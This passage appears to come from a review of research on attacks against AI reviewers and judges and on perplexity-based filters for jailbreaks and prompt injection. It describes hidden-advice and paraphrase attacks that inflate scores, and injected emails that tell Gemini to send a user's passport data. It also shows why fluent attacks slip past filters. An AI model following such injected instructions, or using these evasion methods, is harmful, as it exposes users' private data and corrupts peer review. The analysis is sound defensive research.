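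The human sample is also small. If the 400 answers were spread evenly over the seven conditions, each had about 57. In that case, annotators flagged eight answers written with hidden advice and seven written without any attack. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in flag rates runs from about -10 to +14 percentage points. The true flag rate for answers written with hidden advice would have had to be about a third for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The study can therefore rule out only obvious traces of the attack.

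Alazraki and colleagues add that detection rates hardly varied between annotators, citing a median absolute deviation of zero for every attack. This is weak evidence because each annotator labelled 25 answers, with only three or four from any one attack. If readers flag 14% of the answers with hidden advice, more than half of the annotators will flag none of their three or four, and the median absolute deviation will be zero however much their abilities differ.

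The annotators had also read a description of all six attacks, including the exact template of the invented citation. The rates of 95% to 100% therefore measure how well people find a pattern they have been told to look for. An ordinary reader might well mistake an invented citation for a real one. For the hidden advice, the description explained how the attack works but gave annotators no visible sign to look for.

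The hidden advice had no original text whose meaning it could change, so the researchers checked whether it improved the answers. In a blind rating, experts gave answers with the attack an average of 6.24 out of 10, compared with 6.22 for answers without it. On maths and reasoning questions, 44.2% of answers were correct with the advice and 45.9% without it. The attack therefore raised the judge's mean score by 0.64 points but barely changed the experts' ratings.

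### Finding the altered paper, then the altered paragraph

*Breaking the Reviewer* tested five attacks on papers that language models were reviewing. In the main dataset, the attacks raised the total score by at least one point for 71% to 92% of papers, depending on the attack and the model.

The 31 participants in the human test were master's or doctoral students who knew deep learning and language processing. They first saw a clean paper and an attacked one, and picked the one that seemed manipulated or said they couldn't tell. Guessing between the two would be right half the time. They then read a single attacked paper, knowing which attack had been used, and highlighted the paragraph they thought had been altered.

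*Breaking the Reviewer* gives the results as percentages. Participants who couldn't tell must be left out of the accuracy figures, because for one attack 88% were right and 41% were unsure. Every published percentage fits 29 participants per attack, which yields these counts:

| Attack | Kind of change | BERTScore | Right, of those who chose a paper | Right, of those who marked a paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
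| DeepWordBug | Typos | 0.982 | 8 of 13 (62%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| PuncAttack | Stray punctuation | 0.975 | 15 of 17 (88%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| TextFooler | Word swaps | 0.989 | 10 of 16 (63%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| BERT-Attack | Word swaps | 0.983 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| StyleAdv | Biblical style | 0.856 | 16 of 22 (73%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |

The paper calls BERT-Attack the most stealthy method because participants' accuracy was no better than chance. But if only eight people chose, four correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy of 16% to 84%. The 21 participants who couldn't tell are better evidence that the attack is hard to notice.

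Participants' choices were clearly better than guessing only for PuncAttack (p = 0.002), and the result for StyleAdv was borderline (p = 0.05). Across all five attacks, 53 of 76 choices (70%) were right. If everyone who was unsure had guessed, the figure would have been about 60%. Participants could therefore detect the attacks a little, but the sample was too small to rank the attacks on this task.

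The second task separates them much better. Participants found the typos in 96% of answers and the words that BERT-Attack had swapped in 8%, a gap far too wide to be chance. The paper does not report how often a random guess would find the right paragraph, so two correct answers out of 26 may or may not be better than guessing. The rate for guessing depends on how many paragraphs there were and how many the attack had altered. With one altered paragraph in fifty, it would be 2%.

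Whether participants noticed some attacks depended on the task. When one of two papers contained typos, only 13 of 29 participants chose a paper, and five of those 13 chose the wrong one. Once participants knew to look for typos, almost all of them found one. Readers noticed the biblical style when they saw it beside a clean paper, but few could point to an altered paragraph when they had only the attacked version.

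BERTScore poorly predicts whether people notice these attacks. The paper's average scores all exceed 0.85, the limit that attacks on automated reviewers have used, even though they cover only the sentences that the attack changed. Scores for whole papers would be much higher. The four highest averages lie between 0.975 and 0.989, while the share of participants who found the altered paragraph ranges from 8% to 96%. The attack that made the most drastic changes has the lowest average, so BERTScore does register a complete change of style. The paper reports no perplexity figures for the attacked texts, though it suggests perplexity as a possible defence for future work.

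Nobody asked the participants whether the papers still meant the same, and one of the printed examples suggests that this matters. The original sentence describes a model that can help with "implicit relation discovery". TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon", which readers would find strange. BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit", which reverses the meaning but fits the grammar and the subject, so a reader who hasn't seen the original has no reason to question the word.

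The paper nevertheless attributes BERT-Attack's stealth to its "semantic-preserving synonym substitution". In this example, the swap is hard to notice because the new word makes an ordinary sentence with a different meaning. BAE, which also uses BERT to choose words, had the same weakness in the reader experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

### Paraphrased abstracts

Kaneko's attack has a language model paraphrase a paper's abstract repeatedly, each time with earlier paraphrases and their scores as examples. It keeps only paraphrases within the limits of 0.85 for BERTScore and 1.2 for the perplexity ratio. On the review form of ICLR, a machine learning conference, the original papers averaged 4.2 out of 10. Plain paraphrasing raised the average to 4.6, and the attack raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the attacking model and what it was given to read.

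For the human evaluation, three doctoral students compared 64 randomly chosen abstracts with paraphrases of them. Besides the attack, they rated plain paraphrases and the output of PAIR, an older attack that rewrites text repeatedly without any requirement to keep its meaning. They gave a 2 for meaning if every claim and detail survived, a 1 if some had been altered, omitted or added but the core message remained, and a 0 if the abstract conveyed something substantially different. They rated naturalness as academic writing on a similar scale. These are the averages of the three students' scores:

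| | Meaning (0 to 2) | Naturalness (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| PAIR | 0.57 | 1.47 |
| Kaneko's attack | 1.73 | 1.70 |

Kaneko concludes that the attack preserves meaning and naturalness as well as plain paraphrasing does. The scores support this, but plain paraphrasing is not a very strict standard. The average rating of 1.73 out of 2 means that between 13% and 27% of the ratings were imperfect. The share would be 27% if every imperfect rating was a 1, for some change to the claims or details, and 13% if every one was a 0, for a complete change of meaning.

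Kaneko admits that BERTScore may miss changes in academic claims, and he points to the human evaluation in response. But all of these paraphrases had met the BERTScore limit, and the students still took marks off a fair number of them. The evaluation therefore confirms the problem, at least on a small scale.

The sample was large enough to detect a method that scored as poorly as PAIR, but it was less sensitive to smaller differences. Kaneko tested each student's ratings separately and required a p-value below 0.01. If ratings of the two methods varied independently, one method would have had to score about 0.27 points lower for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is equivalent to losing one point on 17 more of the 64 abstracts. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out a moderate one.

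PAIR's abstracts seemed only slightly less natural than the others, but the students found that many had lost their original meaning. A reader who judged only the English would have missed most of the damage. Kaneko gives no BERTScore or perplexity figures for these abstracts. With the BERTScores, we could check whether a limit of 0.85 rejects the abstracts that people reject, which is the most direct test of the limit that his data allow.

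The students were not asked whether the generated abstracts seemed suspicious, and they already knew which abstract was the original and which was generated. They also did not rate the naturalness of the originals, so the average of 1.70 may be as good as human-written abstracts would score or noticeably worse.

Kaneko found that when a paraphrased abstract earned a higher score, the review tended to have slightly higher perplexity than the review of the original paper. He suggests that this could help detect attacks. However, the comparison needs a review of the original abstract, which a conference that receives only the altered paper doesn't have. He also reports no detection or false-positive rates, so it is unclear whether perplexity could identify an individual attacked paper.

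### Fluent text with altered claims

Word-swap attacks tend to leave words that don't fit, such as "paragon", and readers notice them. A language model that rewrites whole sentences can avoid this problem. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes perhaps the simplest such attack. A language model rewrites a paper once, without searching for the best wording, and the reviewing model then gives the paper a higher score. Authors can do this openly, since no current conference policy forbids it.

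More elaborate versions change a paper's framing. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) left data, equations and results untouched and rewrote sections such as the abstract, related work and discussion. The average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10. Changes that repositioned a paper among earlier work were kept in 49.3% of the rounds that tried them, while local polishing was kept in 27.8%. In one case, a reviewing model criticised a paper for using only two datasets. After the rewrite described them as "complementary data regimes", the model repeated the phrase as a strength. The rewrite changed no numbers and used no odd phrases, so a perplexity check or a reader looking for strange wording would have found little to flag.

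In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that perplexity cannot detect altered claims. They rewrote abstracts by rephrasing them with the same meaning, writing new ones from a summary of the paper, or exaggerating the paper's contributions. They then measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The rewrites from a summary had slightly higher perplexity than the originals. The faithful rephrasings and the exaggerated versions showed no obvious change, so a perplexity limit would not distinguish an honest paraphrase from an inflated one.

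That leaves BERTScore to catch the exaggeration, which a raw limit of 0.85, as in SCOPE, is unlikely to do. Li and colleagues drop this kind of measure from their definition of an acceptable change. If $V(x)$ is the merit that a consensus of expert human reviewers would see in a paper $x$, they allow any altered version $x'$ for which

$$|V(x') - V(x)| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for the usual disagreement among reviewers. This definition is closer to what matters in peer review than the similarity of token vectors. It is also hard to check, because nobody can compute $V$. In practice, Li and colleagues assume that an abstract can't change a paper's merit if the rest of the paper stays the same. For the exaggerated abstracts this is doubtful, since a human reviewer who compares the abstract with the results may well mark the paper down for overclaiming.

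Such a reviewer can't see the original abstract but can check the new claims against the rest of the paper, which may contradict them. If it does, the reviewer would probably blame an overconfident author. Readers of altered film reviews lack this clue, as do readers of other texts that stand alone, such as short news items.

Fluent rewriting also makes a reader's suspicion harder to interpret. In the older experiments, a reader who believed that a computer had altered a text had effectively detected the attack. But many researchers now use language models to polish their writing, and Li and colleagues count such writing as normal. A reader may correctly conclude that a language model wrote an abstract and still have no evidence of an attack. A useful test would mix attacked abstracts with abstracts that a model had only polished. Kaneko's plain paraphrases would have been a suitable comparison,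 but he asked his annotators only about meaning and naturalness. The test would also have to be larger than any of the three studies, because researchers would need about 290 judgements of each kind of abstract to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flag rate from 20% to 30%.

Researchers who do ask about meaning often ask an easier question than whether the claims are the same. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) examines texts that language models had rewritten to evade detectors of machine-written text. The methods' average BERTScores ranged from 0.751 to 0.982. Three annotators examined 300 pairs, and the paper concludes that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and kept to the topic. A rewrite can keep to the topic and still contradict the original, as "explicit relation discovery" does.

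*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), an attack on systems that detect misinformation, also checks that the core factual assertions stay the same. But it gives the rewriting model the BERTScore of its rewrites and advice on how to stay above the limit. A high score then partly reflects how well the model followed this advice, so it is weaker evidence that the meaning survived.

Later papers can omit these distinctions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of attacks on automated reviewing, cites Kaneko's work as evidence that paraphrasing raises scores while preserving the intended meaning, but does not mention the marks his annotators deducted.

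People may disagree even when asked directly whether a rewrite preserves meaning. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-processing researchers compared scientific claims with rewritten versions and found the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of 391 judgements. One researcher found a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. Part of this gap may come from differences in the claims each person received, since most claims had only one judgement. But if experts differ this much with both versions in front of them, an evaluation by three or four people can find that the same attack rarely changes meaning or that it often does, depending on who takes part.

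## Perplexity filters in the defence of language models

Defenders can compute the same perplexity score that some attackers keep low. A company that runs a chatbot can score every incoming message and block those that score above a threshold, or send them for closer inspection.

Interest in such filters grew in 2023, after researchers published a program that gets chatbots to answer harmful requests by adding a string of tokens to the end of each request. The program chooses tokens for their effect on the model, so the string is usually gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on these attacks with five chatbots. The filter missed at most 1% of the attacks on each chatbot.

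### Setting the threshold

A filter also has a false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without added strings. They ran the filter on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for testing chatbots. It flagged 6.3% of these instructions on average when it scored whole prompts, and 8.9% when it scored ten-token windows. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model.

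Jain and colleagues call the loss of one harmless query in ten untenable. The measured rates don't support the claim that perplexity filters have a low false-positive rate, which *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as one of their advantages. This survey of open problems cites Jain and colleagues' work but argues that few false positives occur because legitimate inputs are rarely improbable.

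A defender can instead start from harmless traffic and choose the false-positive rate in advance. If $s(x)$ is the score of a text $x$ and $\alpha$ is the rate the defender will tolerate, the threshold $T$ is the value for which

$$\Pr\bigl(s(x) > T \mid x \text{ is harmless}\bigr) = \alpha .$$

With a sample of 1,000 harmless emails and a tolerated rate of 1%, $T$ lies between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Since only ten emails exceed it, the true rate for similar emails could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. For other kinds of text, such as computer code, the rate could be far higher.

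### Short odd passages in long texts

Because perplexity averages over a whole text, a long ordinary prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 200 ordinary tokens averaging 3 nats each, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish at 9 nats each. The ordinary part has a perplexity of 20 and the whole prompt only 35, which many harmless prompts would exceed. But a ten-token window inside the gibberish has a perplexity of about 8,100, so a filter that flags a text by its highest-perplexity window would easily catch this prompt.

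Checking text in windows also raises the risk of false alarms, because a single odd line can flag a harmless text. Suppose each ten-token window of harmless text has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A 50-token question, with five windows, then has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, while a 2,000-token document, with 200 windows, has an 18% chance. A threshold set on short messages would therefore flag far too many long documents.

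### Harmless text with high perplexity

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) compared 1,407 machine-made attack prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or a language other than English. Specialist writing has a similar problem, because a model assigns low probability to technical terms that were rare in its training data. A strict filter would therefore inconvenience programmers and people who don't write in English more than most other users.

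Many of the high-perplexity harmless prompts were very short, while the attacks were long because they added a string to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of 23 hostile prompts written by people, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text.

### When attacks are rare

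When attacks are rare, most flagged messages can be harmless even at a low false-positive rate, as with the readers who flagged genuine reviews. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 contain a gibberish attack, and its filter flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of everything else. All of these numbers are invented:

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
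| Harmless messages | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 8% of the flagged messages are attacks. If the filter flagged 9% of harmless messages, close to the average that Jain and colleagues measured for windows, the share would fall to 1%. For half of the flagged messages to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Even a sample of 10,000 harmless messages would be small for setting such a threshold, because only about nine would exceed it.

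Detectors based on meaning also raise false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested whether language models could recognise web pages containing hidden instructions for an AI system. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the leading models but still flagged between 3.77% and 4.84% of harmless pages. At a 4% rate, the hypothetical service would have about 4,000 false alarms a day.

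The filter's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what happens to flagged messages. Blocking 999 harmless messages to stop 90 attacks may be unacceptable, but sending all 1,089 to a slower, more accurate check may add very little work. Jain and colleagues also see more promise in using the filter as part of a larger system than in discarding every flagged prompt.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

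Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter on text that an assistant retrieves rather than text its user types. In their main example, a user asks Google's Gemini to summarise some emails, one of which contains instructions to send the user's private information to an attacker. The researchers generated these instructions with three attack programs. Beam Search adds a string of random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write readable English.

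They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails. The table shows the share of attack texts the filter flagged on two versions of Gemini:

| Attack | Wording | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Instructions with random tokens | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | Readable instructions | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable instructions | 0% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues say the filter works extremely well against Beam Search and expect it to work only on attacks that people can't read. The difference between the two kinds of attack is clear, but the detection rates are probably imprecise. A rate of 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16, so the sample may have been that small. If it was, the true rate could be anywhere from 41% to 89%. In another experiment, the filter did best with a 20-token window, flagging 90.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

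The filter looks much weaker in the tests on Gemini 2.0, where the results are for each program's most successful text. The best Beam Search text succeeded in 97.8% of test conversations with the filter and 98.6% without it. The best TAP text succeeded in 99.8% with the filter and 100% without it.

The two sets of results are compatible, even if we ignore the change of model. A filter that flags three quarters of an attacker's texts still misses one quarter, and an attacker who can send the same text to many people needs only one that works. The share of texts a filter flags is therefore a poor measure of its protection against an attacker who can produce many texts.

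The success rate of the best Actor Critic text fell from 96.8% to 65.4% with the filter, although Shi and colleagues say that this program's texts cause no significant jump in perplexity. The filter may have flagged some of these texts because they contained code. The example that Shi and colleagues print includes a line of code, and they list code among the harmless kinds of text that tend to have high perplexity.

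### Hostile and harmless prompts with the same perplexity

Some newer programs produce attack strings that read more like ordinary language. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) asked what a detector can use when overall perplexity doesn't distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. For each of six chatbots, they collected 1,012 hostile prompts from five attack programs. They picked 1,012 harmless prompts with the same distribution of perplexities as the prompts from the three programs that best preserve fluency. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions.

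They looked at next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is before it reads each token. If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ coming next, the entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a hundred give 4.61. Unlike perplexity, the entropy at a given position does not depend on which token came next.

The detector first measures entropy over the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. This provides a typical value and a typical spread. The detector expresses each entropy in the user's message as a distance $Z_t$ from the typical value, in units of the spread, and keeps a running total:

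$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. Suppose three successive tokens have distances of 3, -2 and -2. $W_t$ goes to 3, then 1, then 0, so the spike has no lasting effect. Twenty tokens at a distance of 0.8 bring $W_t$ to 16. The detector therefore responds more to a long, mild change than to one strange word.

The next table compares it with perplexity. AUROC is the probability that a random hostile prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are hostile) with recall (the share of hostile prompts that the detector flags), using the same formula as BERTScore's F1.

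| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed perplexity, F1 | Entropy detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Whole-prompt perplexity performs at chance because the researchers chose the harmless prompts to produce that result. Its F1 is 0.67 on every model, the same as flagging every prompt would score. Windowed perplexity does much better, so even fairly fluent attack strings often contain a locally improbable passage. The best window length ranged from 1 to 15 tokens across models.

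The entropy detector's advantage comes mainly from the running total. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same method on LLaMA-2-7B to the negative log-probability of each token, the quantity that perplexity averages, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87. The token probabilities therefore still contained evidence of an attack that averaging over the whole prompt had removed.

This detector would also raise too many false alarms to work alone. On LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1, 20% of its alarms were on harmless prompts. With an F1 of 0.82, this implies it flagged about a fifth of all harmless prompts. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because the test prompts were deliberately difficult. The detector also no longer outperformed the best windowed filter when the researchers set the threshold without one attack program and then tested it on that program. Its average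 F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the filter.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using perplexity to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a language model that checks for unsafe content. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, this avoided 42.2% of the calls to LLaMA Guard with no loss in F1. Attacks made up 4.2% of the stream, a share based on how much toxic and unsafe input appears in real chat logs. Machine-made attack strings are presumably much rarer than toxic messages, so a larger share of alarms would be false in a real service.

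### Odd wording and hostile purpose

Alon and Kamfonas suggest that perplexity resembles people's sense of what real text looks like, and so detects gibberish. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that people had selected for quality, so it tends to give low probabilities to strings that people would never write. The explanation is plausible for extreme cases. A person who opened one of the Beam Search emails would notice the run of unrelated words, fragments and digits as surely as a filter would.

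The agreement breaks down when a hostile text is fluent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that a perplexity detector flagged none of 100 fluent hostile prompts across six models and five thresholds, a total of 3,000 records. Such prompts can still be obvious to a person. One of the TAP emails in the Gemini study is addressed to an AI assistant, claims that urgent server maintenance is under way, and demands an email containing the user's passport number. A recipient would hardly mistake it for an ordinary message, even though every sentence is normal English.

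Odd wording and an evident hostile purpose are therefore separate reasons for a reader to become suspicious, and perplexity responds only to the first. The last column of this table is an inference, because neither the Gemini study nor the entropy study showed its texts to readers:

| Text | Perplexity filter | Attentive reader |
|---|---|---|
| Request followed by gibberish | Usually flags it | Notices the gibberish |
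| Fluent email ordering an AI to send private data | Usually passes it | Notices the purpose |
| Harmless code or specialist writing | Often flags it | Finds it normal, if familiar with the subject |
| Fluent text with a concealed purpose | Usually passes it | May notice nothing |

A text with low perplexity has ordinary wording, but a person may still notice the attack in it. People do miss some fluent attacks. In Alazraki and colleagues' experiment on LLM judges, annotators flagged answers written with hidden advice almost as rarely as answers written without any attack.

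Fluent attacks also differ in how obvious their purpose is. Another text in the Gemini study is disguised as a registration message from a cultural exchange programme and asks for passport details. It resembles an ordinary phishing email, which some people would recognise and others would believe. A perplexity filter would probably treat it much like the TAP email, because both consist of common words in a normal order.

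A person can notice either email only by reading it. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise unread messages may see only the summary, and the assistant may already have followed the instructions by then.
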